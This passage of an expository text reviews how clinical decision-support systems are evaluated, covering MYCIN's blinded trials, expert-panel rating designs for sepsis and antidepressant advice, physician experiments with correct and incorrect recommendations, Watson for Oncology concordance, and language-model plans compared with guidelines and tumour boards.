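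*The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, describes two early tests of the program. In each, specialists reviewed its advice on 15 patients, knowing that it came from a computer, and approval was about 75%. The developers had wanted at least 90%, but they had no ratings of human specialists for comparison. Some reviewers may also have judged the program more strictly than they would have judged a colleague.

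Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, dealt with both problems. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis. For each case the team collected ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had received, and those of five Stanford specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student. They put the prescriptions into one format and shuffled them. Eight specialists from other institutions, who did not know that one prescriber was a program, wrote down their own treatment for each case, then rated each prescription as equivalent to theirs, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable.

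| Prescriber | Ratings of equivalent or acceptable (of 80) | Cases accepted by at least five of eight evaluators (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five specialists | 55.5% on average (42.5–62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

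The ten prescribers differed by more than chance would explain, but MYCIN's lead over the best Stanford specialist was only two ratings out of 80. The significance test appears to have used one total per evaluator and prescriber. If so, it did not account for the chance that ten other patients would have produced a different ranking. The results suggest that MYCIN did about as well as specialists on hard cases of meningitis.

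A later analysis provided the missing upper benchmark by measuring how often the evaluators approved of each other's treatments. Most of their own treatments matched one of the ten prescriptions, so the other evaluators had in effect rated them too. On average, these experts approved of 69.9% of each other's treatments, so even their own treatments would have missed a 90% target.

### Choosing the cases

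Reviewers can read perhaps a few dozen cases, so the choice of cases largely determines the result. A review of a learned policy needs routine cases, because they are the most common, and difficult ones, because clinicians might want help with them. It also needs cases where the policy's recommendation differs from the clinician's decision, because following the recommendation would change the patient's care.

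A sample with extra difficult and discordant cases no longer resembles the whole patient population. To estimate an overall rate, the analyst has to weight each group by its true share of decisions. In an invented review, experts read 50 cases from each of three groups:

| Group | Share of all decisions | Recommendations rated acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, policy matches the clinician | 70% | 96% |
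| Routine, policy differs | 20% | 70% |
| Difficult | 10% | 50% |

The weighted rate is 0.7 × 96 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.1 × 50 = 86%, whereas a simple average over the 150 cases gives 72%. As with agreement rates, the analyst should report the separate rates too.

"Difficult" also needs a definition that a computer can apply. In their 2026 sepsis study, Sivaraman and colleagues used four:

- an organ failure (SOFA) score of 10 or more
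- abnormal readings in at least five of eight body systems or types of test
- at least four plausible treatments, according to their model
- plausible treatments that lie at least two steps apart on a grid of fluid and vasopressor options

Under each definition, a patient counted as complex if the condition held in at least a fifth of the four-hour steps. The widest definition, based on treatments that are far apart, covered 40% of patients, and the narrowest, based on the number of treatments, covered 16%.

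Cases in which a policy disagrees with clinicians need checking at the level of detail that reviewers will use. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, chose four decisions at which a copy of the AI Clinician recommended something substantially different from clinicians' usual treatment. But the clinicians in the study could choose only whether to start or raise each drug, stop or lower it, or leave it unchanged. On that coarser scale, the program's advice matched what a majority of senior physicians chose in two of the four cases.

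### Hiding the source and rating every action

Wording all plans the same way hides most clues to their origin, but doses can still reveal which plans came from a program. Learned policies often recommend the median of a dose level, which may be an amount no doctor would order. One clinician in the 2023 study compared 75 mL of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". Rounding the doses in every plan to customary amounts before the review removes this clue, but reviewers should judge the exact doses separately if patients would receive them.

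A different design avoids the problem by having experts rate every available action before they see any program's output. Sivaraman and colleagues (2026) recruited a panel of five intensive care physicians, each with at least 15 years' experience. For each of six patients, the panel scored 14 to 16 possible treatments from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues used the same design for depression, with five specialists grading 24 antidepressants as a poor, fair or best choice for each of five invented patients.

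Researchers can reuse such ratings to score any number of policies, including retrained versions, and any clinician who treats the same case. The ratings can also cover plans that a policy cannot recommend. For example, the sepsis panel rated conditional plans, such as giving fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the patient doesn't respond, which were not among the program's 12 options.

Expert review takes time. The sepsis panel had to give 440 ratings to cover 88 treatments for six patients. The forms in one of the early MYCIN studies were also long, and some evaluators took more than a year to return them. Merging identical plans saves work. The 100 prescriptions in the meningitis study contained only about 42 different treatments. But a few hidden duplicates are worth keeping, because they test whether reviewers are consistent. In that study, evaluators rated identical treatments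 for the same patient differently in 22 instances and rejected a treatment identical to their own in 15. Some had apparently reacted to the doses, although they were told to judge only the choice of drug.

### Disagreement within the panel

Two randomly chosen MYCIN evaluators agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable 59.1% of the time. The evaluators approved of 53.5% of prescriptions overall, so two people approving independently at that rate would agree 0.535² + 0.465² = 50% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore only about 0.18. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, there was no two-thirds majority either way. The disagreement was spread fairly evenly over cases and prescribers, so dropping a few cases or prescribers would not have removed it.

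When experts are this divided, a policy's score against one correct answer would depend mostly on whose answer the analyst picked. Scoring against a set of permitted actions is fairer, but the size of the set depends on how many experts must approve each action. MYCIN recommended penicillin alone for a patient with meningococcal meningitis. Four evaluators had prescribed the same, but the other four rejected MYCIN's choice because they wanted to add a second drug. The recommendation passes if half the experts are enough, but fails if a majority must approve. Analysts can report the policy's score under both rules, and under a stricter one that excludes any action an expert considers dangerous.

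Combining ratings into a single score can hide a minority opinion. The sepsis panel discussed a treatment if its ratings differed by more than three points, which happened for 28 of the 88 treatments. For the rest, it used the median rating. A treatment rated 2, 5, 5, 5 and 5 would therefore score 5 without discussion, even though one expert expected it to do harm. The antidepressant study used the most common of three grades as the score, but a panel of five that splits 2–2–1 has no most common grade. Publishing the individual ratings would let readers see such splits.

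Which sepsis treatments count as good also depends heavily on the cut-off applied to the panel's ratings. The panel considered 26 of the 88 treatments at least somewhat likely to help, including at least three for every patient. For the main analysis, however, Sivaraman and colleagues counted only each patient's top-scoring treatments as *optimal*, which left between one and four per patient. A physician could therefore choose a treatment outside the optimal set that the panel still considered at least somewhat likely to help.

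### Acceptance, explanation and better decisions

A high score in an expert review means that clinicians would accept the recommendations. They may also be able to explain them. Neither means that showing the recommendations would improve anyone's decisions. Advice to leave norepinephrine unchanged in a stable patient is acceptable and easy to explain, but it is no help to a doctor who was going to do that anyway. The benefit is a difference between two groups of decisions:

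effect of advice = share of good choices with the advice − share of good choices without it

"Good" here means within the permitted set, or within a part of it that the researchers chose beforehand. The effect of the advice can be negative even when most of it is sound, if clinicians make mistakes by following the rest. Poor advice can in principle have a positive effect, if an odd suggestion makes clinicians look at the patient again. To measure the effect, researchers have to randomize which decisions come with advice.

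### A sepsis model that did worse in complex cases

The 2026 sepsis study combined such an experiment with a test on past records. Its program finds the 100 past cases most similar to a patient's, calculates the in-hospital death rate for each of 12 treatments, and recommends the treatment with the lowest rate. Each treatment has about eight cases on average, so the estimate for an uncommon treatment may depend on one or two deaths.

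On the 6,928 patient records mentioned earlier, the program matched 67.6% of clinicians' fluid choices and 90.5% of their vasopressor choices. Its value, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 2.97 points higher than the clinicians' (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61). The reward was 15 points for survival and −15 for death, plus small amounts for changes in organ failure. If the whole difference came from deaths, and ignoring discounting, mortality would fall by about 10 percentage points. That reduction is suspiciously large, as was the AI Clinician's estimate.

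The advantage disappeared in three of the four groups of complex cases:

| Group | Patients | Program's value minus clinicians' (95% interval) | Difference from patients outside the group (95% interval) | p for that difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal readings in many systems | 1,465 | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) | −6.00 (−9.73 to −1.42) | 0.026 |
| Plausible treatments far apart | 2,767 | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) | −4.83 (−8.11 to −1.29) | 0.026 |
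| Many plausible treatments | 1,104 | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) | −4.78 (−8.56 to 0.82) | 0.09 |
| High organ failure score | 1,819 | 2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) | −0.14 (−4.26 to 3.19) | 0.94 |

The program's advantage was significantly smaller in the first two groups than in other patients. The program was not significantly worse than clinicians in any of the four groups, since every interval in the third column includes zero. Severity alone did not seem to be the problem, because the estimate for patients with high organ failure scores was close to the overall estimate. The program also agreed with clinicians less often in complex cases, matching 74.6% of their vasopressor decisions when many treatments were plausible.

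### What 228 physicians did with the advice

Sivaraman and colleagues then had 228 American critical care physicians each treat at least four of six complex cases. They randomly assigned each physician to one form of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician received no advice on one randomly chosen case.

| Advice shown | Optimal choices | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice | Odds ratio compared with no advice (95% interval) | p |
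|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – | – | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% | 1.69 (1.10 to 2.58) | 0.077 |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% | 1.08 (0.72 to 1.63) | 0.98 |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% | 0.81 (0.54 to 1.22) | 0.74 |

No form of advice produced significantly better or worse choices than no advice. The only significant difference was between the single recommendation and the options to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, p = 0.002). The difference between the single recommendation and the options to consider was not significant (p = 0.14), although its interval in the table lies above 1, apparently because only the p-values are adjusted for the number of comparisons.

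Other analyses of the same choices gave results in the same direction, with varying strength. The team had originally planned to compare the full seven-point scores. On that measure, the single recommendation did better than the options to avoid, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and its odds ratio compared with no advice was 1.22 (0.89 to 1.67). A supplementary analysis that counted "good enough" treatments and adjusted for the quality of the advice found a significant gain over no advice (odds ratio 2.26, p = 0.008). A real benefit is plausible, but the experiment does not establish one.

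Physicians without advice already made optimal choices 47.1% of the time, so 15.3 points of the 24.5-point gap between 56.3% and 31.8% come from their own judgement. Seeing the program's recommendation accounts for at most the other 9.2 points. The 31.8% figure could also have been quite different with other patients, because the program gave only one recommendation for each of six patients. The figure is about what one would expect if the advice was optimal for two of them.

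On the treatment grid, a plan is *adjacent* to the recommendation if it agrees on one drug and differs by one step on the other. When the advice was poor, 38.8% of physicians who saw the single recommendation chose an adjacent plan, compared with 25.5% of those who saw no advice. When the advice was good, seeing it lowered the share from 48.7% to 21.3%. The increase with poor advice was not significant by itself, but the decrease with good advice was, and the two changes differed significantly from each other. With poor advice, adjacent plans were also far more likely to be optimal than plans further from the recommendation.

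The team calls this *advice adaptation* and suggests that an unexpected recommendation made physicians reassess the patient. One participant reported spending more time on the cases because it felt as if someone was watching. If the benefit comes from reassessing the patient, an arbitrary recommendation might help as much as the program's, which a further experiment could test. The benefit also depends on how wrong the advice is. Moving towards a poor plan helps if a good plan is close to it, but can do harm if the good plan lies in the opposite direction. Sivaraman and colleagues added this analysis after collecting the data, so the finding needs to be confirmed with new cases.

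Physicians were less successful at correcting advice about what to avoid. When the program warned against a treatment that the panel had rated highly, the share choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

### Ignoring, trusting and negotiating

In the 2023 study, 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud while they worked, which shows how they reached such decisions. Each chose treatments for four patients from the records, the first without advice. For the second, the program gave only its recommendation. For the third, it added a chart of the readings that had most influenced how it classified the patient, and for the fourth, a ranking of five alternative treatments.

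Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the clinicians into four groups by their behaviour over the three decisions with advice:

- Seven *ignored* it throughout, usually because they were already confident in their own plan.
- Twelve *negotiated*, accepting some parts of a recommendation and rejecting or postponing others.
- Three *considered* it, either adopting the whole recommendation or none of it.
- Two *trusted* at least part of it every time.

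One negotiator accepted the advice to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and added some. Another agreed with the vasopressor but wanted to try fluid first and wait a couple of hours. A measure that records only "followed" or "not followed" would count both decisions as "not followed", even though the advice affected at least one of them.

Such a measure can also count agreement as influence. Clinicians chose the program's plan in about 42% of the 72 decisions with advice, or roughly 30. But the team coded what clinicians said and found that they had changed their plan completely to fit the recommendation in only 12 decisions. In most of the other decisions that matched, they probably would have chosen the same plan anyway, as clinicians without advice did a third of the time.

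Clinicians rated the program 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it showed the chart of influential readings than when it gave only its recommendation, but they agreed with it about equally often in both conditions. Everyone saw the conditions in the same order, so growing familiarity could account for some of the higher rating. The chart also did little to explain the recommended treatment, because it showed only why the program had put the patient in a certain group. One clinician asked why a low level of urea in the blood should lead to fluids and not vasopressors, which the chart did not explain.

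Some clinicians objected because they needed information that no explanation could supply. Eleven wanted to examine the patient first, for example by using ultrasound or by raising the legs to see whether blood pressure responded. Developers should record such requests during an expert review, because they show which recommendations depend on information missing from the policy's data.

### When the advice is wrong

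A policy that is usually right can still make clinicians' decisions worse. The antidepressant experiment tested this with 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists. Each chose a drug in 17 scenarios: five without advice, eight with a correct recommendation and four with an incorrect one. Jacobs and colleagues wrote the recommendations but presented them as the output of machine learning. A choice scored 1 if the expert panel had graded it best, 0.5 if fair and 0 if poor.

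Clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice, 0.384 with correct advice and 0.299 with incorrect advice. The drop with incorrect advice was significant (p = 0.0018), but the gain with correct advice was not. Over all the scenarios with advice, the average was 0.356, almost the same as without advice. Always following the advice would have scored 0.667.

These averages give a rough break-even point. If a share q of the advice is correct, the expected score is 0.299 + 0.085q, which reaches 0.357 when q is 0.68. By this estimate, a program would have to be right about two times in three to avoid making decisions worse, and one that was always right would raise the average by less than 0.03. The exact numbers would differ for other clinicians and treatments, but the experiment shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide to a policy's usefulness.

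Explanations did not prevent incorrect recommendations from misleading clinicians. When an incorrect recommendation came with a list of four features of the patient's history that supposedly supported it, the average score fell to 0.262. This was the only type of explanation with which scores were significantly lower for incorrect advice than for no advice, although scores did not differ significantly between types. An explanation can make a bad recommendation more persuasive, though it does not always do so.

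Clinicians also did not seem to notice when they were doing worse. Their confidence in their choices was 3.67 out of 5 without advice and 3.62 with incorrect advice. Those who knew more about machine learning rated the recommendations as more useful, yet those who called themselves extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar at all. Asking clinicians whether advice helped them therefore cannot replace scoring their choices.

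### Unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

Doctors judging written cases can't examine the patient or talk to colleagues. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) created more realistic conditions with a mannequin, working monitors, paper charts and an experimenter playing the nurse. Thirty-eight intensive care physicians each treated six simulated sepsis patients. They prescribed hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw a recommendation and prescribed again. They then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

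The researchers wrote all the recommendations, four safe and two unsafe for each physician. The unsafe ones called for far too much or too little of a drug, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaking heart valves and high blood pressure. According to the companion paper *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels.

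Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract gives a rejection rate of 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that figure includes cases where the physician did not stop the recommendation and asked for a senior opinion. A senior doctor would probably have stopped most of these, but none took part at that point. The errors were extreme, so physicians would probably stop fewer of the subtler ones.

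The practical effect of these rates depends on how common unsafe recommendations are. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 are unsafe. At the simulated rates, physicians would stop about 17 of them and let three through, but they would also stop about 284 of the 980 safe ones. Only about one in 18 of the stopped recommendations would be unsafe. A third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe, so physicians had more reason to stay alert than they would with a policy that rarely fails.

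Eye-tracking data from half of the physicians show that they looked at the program's screen more often when the recommendation was unsafe, but did not look more at its explanations or go back to the monitor and chart. They may have recognised the bad advice simply by comparing the dose with the one they already had in mind. If so, asking doctors for their own plan before showing the recommendation, as this experiment did, could be a useful safeguard. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it cannot show how much difference the order made.

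Colleagues can weaken this safeguard. In one unsafe case per physician, the nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to change the physician's mind about stopping the recommendation. Almost all the physicians kept to their decision, but two junior doctors who had stopped an unsafe recommendation then agreed to let it go ahead.

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) proposes that a policy should require more evidence the more immediate and irreversible its actions are. A doctor can usually reconsider an antidepressant at a later visit, but a wrong norepinephrine dose can harm a patient within minutes. Experiments with users of a policy that sets such doses should therefore include deliberately wrong recommendations, including some with errors small enough to look reasonable, and measure how many reach the patient before anyone intervenes.

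## Checking treatment advice from language models

The policies examined so far choose from a short list of actions, so a computer can compare each choice directly with a rule or a record. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, gives its advice in sentences. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that one in five American physicians routinely consults such models for second opinions. To check a written plan, someone must split it into separate actions, match each to a guideline statement, and look for anything the plan leaves out.

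### Scoring a short plan

Suppose a language model advises on the 80 kg man from the fluid example. He has septic shock with a MAP of 58 mm Hg and has had no treatment. The model's plan is to give 2.4 litres of crystalloid over three hours, start norepinephrine if his MAP is still below 75, order a CT scan of the head and ask a cardiologist to see him. For brevity, the example uses only three recommendations from the 2026 sepsis guideline.

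| Item | Model's plan | Guideline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid | 2.4 litres of crystalloid in three hours | At least 30 mL/kg (2.4 litres) in three hours | Match |
| Vasopressor | Norepinephrine if MAP stays below 75 | Vasopressor if pressure stays low after fluid, with a target of 65 | Wrong condition |
| Antibiotics | Nothing | Within one hour | Omission |
| Head scan | CT scan | Nothing | Addition |
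| Cardiology | Consultation | Nothing | Addition |

The plan fully satisfies one of the three recommendations (33%). A scorer who ignored the condition on norepinephrine would count two (67%). The guideline supports one of the plan's four actions as written (25%). The most dangerous fault is the lack of antibiotics, which is easy to miss because nothing in the plan points to it. A scorer therefore has to start from the recommendations that apply to the patient, not from the plan.

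The wrong condition changes treatment only for some patients. If fluid raises the man's MAP to 70, the plan adds norepinephrine even though his pressure is already above the target. If fluid raises it only to 60, the plan and the guideline lead to the same treatment. Scorers can check a condition by working out what the plan would do at several values like these.

The percentages also depend on how finely the scorer splits the text into actions. "Routine blood tests" could count as one action or five. Vague advice, such as starting a vasopressor "if needed", cannot be checked, and counting it as correct would reward vagueness. A team should decide how to split the text and treat vague advice before scoring, and have two people split a sample of plans independently.

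Wu and colleagues scored plans action by action on a large scale. They took 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists and drew up 4,249 possible actions, each rated by three physicians for benefit and harm. A model loses nothing for choosing one of two equally good antibiotics, but it loses points for recommending a harmful action or leaving out a necessary one. The safety score for a case is

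safety = 1 − (total harm points, capped at the points for one severe error) ÷ (points for one severe error)

Suppose a severe error carries a penalty of 10 points, a moderate one 3 and a mild one 1. If the missing antibiotics count as severe, the plan for the 80 kg man scores 0. If the model adds antibiotics, and raters call the wrong threshold moderate and the head scan mild, the plan scores 1 − 4 ÷ 10 = 60%. Because the penalty is capped, further errors don't lower the score of a plan that already contains a severe one.

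Among the 31 models tested, omissions made up 50.2% of all harmful errors and 76.6% of severe ones. The choice of cases and actions explains part of this, since omissions also made up 63.9% of severe errors for a program that picked actions at random. Eight language models suggested the possible actions and physicians checked them for plausibility, so the test could miss the omission of an action that none of the eight had suggested.

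Systems can rank differently by number of errors than by number of patients affected. The two worst models made about 40 severe errors over the 100 cases, while a program that only offered reassurance made 29. But the program made severe errors in about 29% of cases, compared with at most 22% for any model.

### Watson for Oncology

Results from an earlier program, IBM's Watson for Oncology, had already shown how much measured agreement depends on the definition of a match. Watson, which specialists at a New York cancer centre had helped to train, sorted cancer treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Researchers usually counted a match if the doctors' treatment was in either of the first two groups. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) used this definition to pool nine studies with 2,463 patients. A match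 is more likely under this definition when Watson puts more treatments in those two groups. If it put four of six possible treatments there, a doctor who picked one of the six at random would match it two times in three.

Match rates varied by place and type of cancer. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, a 2019 paper, lists 96.4% for lung cancer and 81% for colon cancer at one tumour board in India. In a Thai study of 590 cases, the rates for past patients ranged from 56% for cervical cancer to 94% for rectal cancer. In a Chinese review, Watson matched doctors in 79% of breast cancer cases, and the main reason for disagreement was cost.

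Local guidelines can account for whether patients can obtain and afford a treatment. The Chinese breast cancer guideline used in *Assessing the decision quality of artificial intelligence and oncologists of different experience* (Han, Pan and colleagues, 2023) usually places a treatment with strong evidence in its second tier if the treatment is hard to obtain or too expensive for most patients. A program trained in New York could recommend that treatment first, which would fit the evidence but be of little use to a patient who could not get the drug.

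Watson's match rate also depends on which doctors it is compared with. Han and colleagues cite a study in which Watson's recommendations matched those of junior physicians more closely (0.68) than those of senior (0.54) or mid-career ones (0.49). They suggest that junior doctors often keep closer to guidelines because they have less experience to draw on. A hospital could therefore raise the match rate by comparing Watson with less experienced staff.

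Keikes, Medlock and colleagues (2018), in *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, proposed replacing yes-or-no concordance with a grade from −2 to +2 for each treatment option. Under this scheme, recommending a treatment that the guideline rules out is a worse disagreement than omitting one that the guideline supports. The grades for each case add up to a total between −12 and +12. A case also gets a red flag if Watson recommends chemotherapy that the guideline does not support, and an orange flag if Watson lists such chemotherapy for consideration.

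The test used 190 invented patients who had had surgery for colon cancer, designed to cover every branch of the Dutch guideline. The median total was +3. Watson's advice received red flags in 69 cases (36%) and orange flags in another 96 (51%). When scored against the American guideline, the same advice had a median of +5 and no flags, so its apparent overuse of chemotherapy came from differences between the two guidelines. Rare combinations of patient characteristics counted as much as common ones, so the 36% is not an estimate for real patients.

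The totals still need to be read alongside the flags. The range of totals implies six options per case, so five perfect grades and one −2 add up to +8, which looks good even if the −2 stands for chemotherapy that could harm the patient. The flags are also incomplete because they mark only excessive treatment. Some totals against the American guideline were as low as −4 without any flag, which suggests that Watson had omitted or given too little weight to treatments that the guideline supports.

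### Three visits with simulated patients

Treatment plans have to change as a patient responds, which a single written case cannot test. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, a research system from Google, over three visits per patient. Trained actors played 100 patients by text chat. Each actor went through the same scenario twice, once with AMIE and once with one of 21 primary care physicians, in random order and without being told which was which. Both AMIE and the physicians could consult 627 British guideline documents. Three specialists, also blinded, rated every plan, and the study used the median rating.

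| Share of plans rated favourably | Visit | AMIE | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments aligned with guidelines | 2 | 93% | 75% |
| | 3 | 97% | 79% |
| Tests aligned with guidelines | 1 | 91% | 77% |
| | 2 | 94% | 76% |
| | 3 | 93% | 82% |

All five differences were statistically significant. The paper reports 91% and 87% for treatments at the first visit, with a p-value of 0.014, but a gap of four cases in 100 is too small to produce that value in the paired test the team used. The same percentages appear for a different measure with a p-value of 0.541, so the treatment figures are probably a misprint.

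AMIE may have outscored the physicians partly because it wrote its recommendations more precisely. Specialists rated its treatment recommendations as sufficiently precise in 95% or 96% of cases, compared with 62% to 67% for the physicians. A physician who wrote "prescribe an antibiotic" may have had the right drug in mind, but a rater could not confirm it. The physicians also worked in Canada and India, where British guidelines are less familiar. Asking the physicians to complete each vague instruction before the rating would show how much of the gap came from their decisions rather than their notes.

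The scenarios also favoured guideline-based answers. The team built each around a definite diagnosis and a pair of guidelines, whereas real patients often have problems that no guideline fits. The actors typed their symptoms, so nobody could physically examine them, and the visits were a day or two apart instead of weeks or months.

The study's most important limit is that the scripts set out each patient's test results and response to treatment in advance, so a poor plan at the first visit could not make the patient worse at the second. Similarly, a policy tested on old records cannot change what happened next. The study is good evidence that AMIE can revise a plan when it receives new information, but it cannot show whether patients would do better under AMIE's plans. Liévin and colleagues say the system is not ready for clinical use.

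### Comparing models with tumour boards

Many studies compare language models with tumour boards, meetings at which specialists from several fields agree on a cancer patient's treatment. Early results varied widely. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a 2026 review, lists two studies that each tested ChatGPT-3.5 on 20 breast cancer cases. The model matched the board in 50% of cases in one study and 83% in the other. The cases, the instructions and the scoring may therefore matter as much as the model.

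In *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy*, Tini, Novi and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on 101 brain and spinal tumour cases from May 2024 to May 2025. Its answer on whether to give radiotherapy matched the tumour board's in 76% of cases and an independent specialist's in 79%. The specialist matched the board in 90%, a useful upper benchmark.

GPT-4 recommended radiotherapy less often than a European guideline did, but more often than the board did. In the simpler cases, where the guideline gave a clear answer, all 14 of GPT-4's disagreements with it were failures to recommend radiotherapy. In 18 of its 24 disagreements with the board, GPT-4 recommended radiotherapy and the board did not. Both patterns are possible because the board often withheld radiotherapy that the guideline called for.

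In 45 cases where GPT-4 and the doctors both recommended radiotherapy, GPT-4's target area matched the doctors' in only two thirds. Radiation aimed at the wrong area can miss the tumour, so counting the other third as matches overstates the agreement.

As with learned policies, a model's match rate should be compared with the rate achieved by always giving the most common answer. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, a 2026 study of liver, pancreas and bile-duct cancers, found 60–70% agreement between several models and the multidisciplinary board. The board had chosen chemotherapy in 77 of 107 cases, so a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have matched it 72% of the time.

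The problem of the reference standard remains with newer models. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 Thinking the relevant guidelines and 30 cases from 2025 and early 2026. They ran each case three times and took the majority answer. The model and the hospital's tumour board each fully matched the German guideline in 21 cases (70%). Both matched it in 17 cases, only the model in four, only the board in four, and neither in five.

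If the board had been the only standard, some of the model's guideline-based answers would have counted as errors. The model was also inconsistent. When the team checked its answers against three sets of guidelines, all three runs agreed in only 68% of the comparisons. A doctor who asks once sees a single run, so results based on the majority answer may overstate the model's performance.

Zoller, Kalz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent*, tested HemaGuide, an agent for blood cancers. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as document searches. HemaGuide can consult guideline flowcharts, the medical literature and more than 2,000 past decisions from its home hospital in Heidelberg. In a trial at that hospital, HemaGuide wrote its advice the day before each board meeting,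 and the board decided without seeing the advice. The advice matched the board's decision in 53 of 64 cases (82.8%). In Munich, whose past decisions HemaGuide did not have, it matched in 454 of 555 cases (81.8%). The Munich result is more informative because some of the agreement in Heidelberg could come from copying that board's habits.

Two haematologists scored each plan out of ten, with up to four points for the drugs, two for the aim of treatment, and four for dosing and the patient's risks. A plan needed at least eight points to count as a match. It could therefore pass with no points for its aim if it got full marks for the rest, although the aim may be the difference between trying to cure a patient and trying to keep them comfortable. Such plans may be rare, but a minimum score for each part would rule them out.

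The threshold can also be too strict. In Munich, 57% of the disagreements involved a different drug combination that was still consistent with guidelines. Adding these combinations to the permitted set would raise the agreement rate from 82% to about 92%. Independent experts should decide which ones to add, since the study team classified the disagreements itself.

### Extra tests and referrals

The three-part HemaGuide score does not cover unnecessary tests or referrals, and neither do most concordance scores. Gehrisch, Kirkgöz and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between GPT-4 and a multidisciplinary tumor board in pancreatic cancer*, compared only the broad strategy, such as starting with surgery or chemotherapy, and found 73.3% agreement in 45 patients. In 28 of the 33 matching cases, GPT-4 added further recommendations, which did not affect the score.

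A 2026 study in *NEJM AI* compared the cost of care recommended by AI systems and by physicians. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians*, the researchers gave 24 AI systems the notes from 200 real outpatient and emergency visits and priced every test and referral at Medicare rates. The systems' plans cost $314 per visit on average, about 3.2 times the physicians' average of $97. Extra tests and extra referrals contributed about equally to the difference. The systems also recommended nearly twice as many new drugs as the physicians did. Telling the systems to consider cost reduced the cost difference but did not eliminate it.

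In two thirds of the visits, the physician ordered no tests, but every system recommended some. The share of the physician's tests that the model also ordered is undefined for those visits, so a score based on it would leave out the patients for whom the models added the most tests. On the remaining visits, a model that ordered every available test would score 100%.

Extra tests can harm patients as well as cost money. Laboratories often set the normal range so that about 5% of healthy people fall outside it. A healthy person who has ten independent tests has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one abnormal result, which may lead to more tests or to treatment for a disease they do not have.

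Still, not all of the $217 difference is waste. The physicians had seen the patients and could rule out some problems by examining them, while the systems had only notes. Some physicians may also have ordered too little, and the cost comparison does not measure how often an extra test would have found something. In the pancreatic cancer study, experts judged 20 of GPT-4's 28 sets of additions relevant and accurate, five partly so, and three irrelevant. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, a 2026 study of 17 patients, a small model identified a scan finding that nobody had followed up, and the board changed its plan.

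Ordering more does not protect against omissions either. The models that Wu and colleagues tested recommended between 5 and 14 actions per case on average, and those that recommended more did not make clearly fewer harmful errors. A model can order many tests and still omit the most important one. But the safest models recommended neither the fewest nor the most actions of doubtful value, so penalising every addition could make advice worse. Wu and colleagues told their raters to ignore cost, and a doubtful test does not lower the safety score, although a separate measure counts it. An evaluation should report omissions, harmful additions, doubtful additions and total cost separately, because in a single score, savings on tests could offset a missed treatment.

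### Language models as judges of adherence

Splitting and scoring thousands of plans by hand takes a long time, so researchers have started to use language models instead. Lu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check a program that chose whether to help intensive care patients breathe with a high flow of oxygen through the nose or with air pushed in through a mask. The researchers gave Claude summaries of two guidelines, the patient's data and notes, and the program's choice. Claude assessed whether the choice fitted the guidelines and then made its own recommendation.

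Three intensive care physicians reviewed 20 of these recommendations. They found that 19 followed the guidelines but agreed overall with only 13, so they disagreed with at least six that followed the guidelines. Claude had missed reasons to avoid the mask, such as vomiting blood or confusion, which its instructions did not emphasise. The physicians found errors or important gaps in 11 of the 20 explanations and thought that two could have led to severe harm or death.

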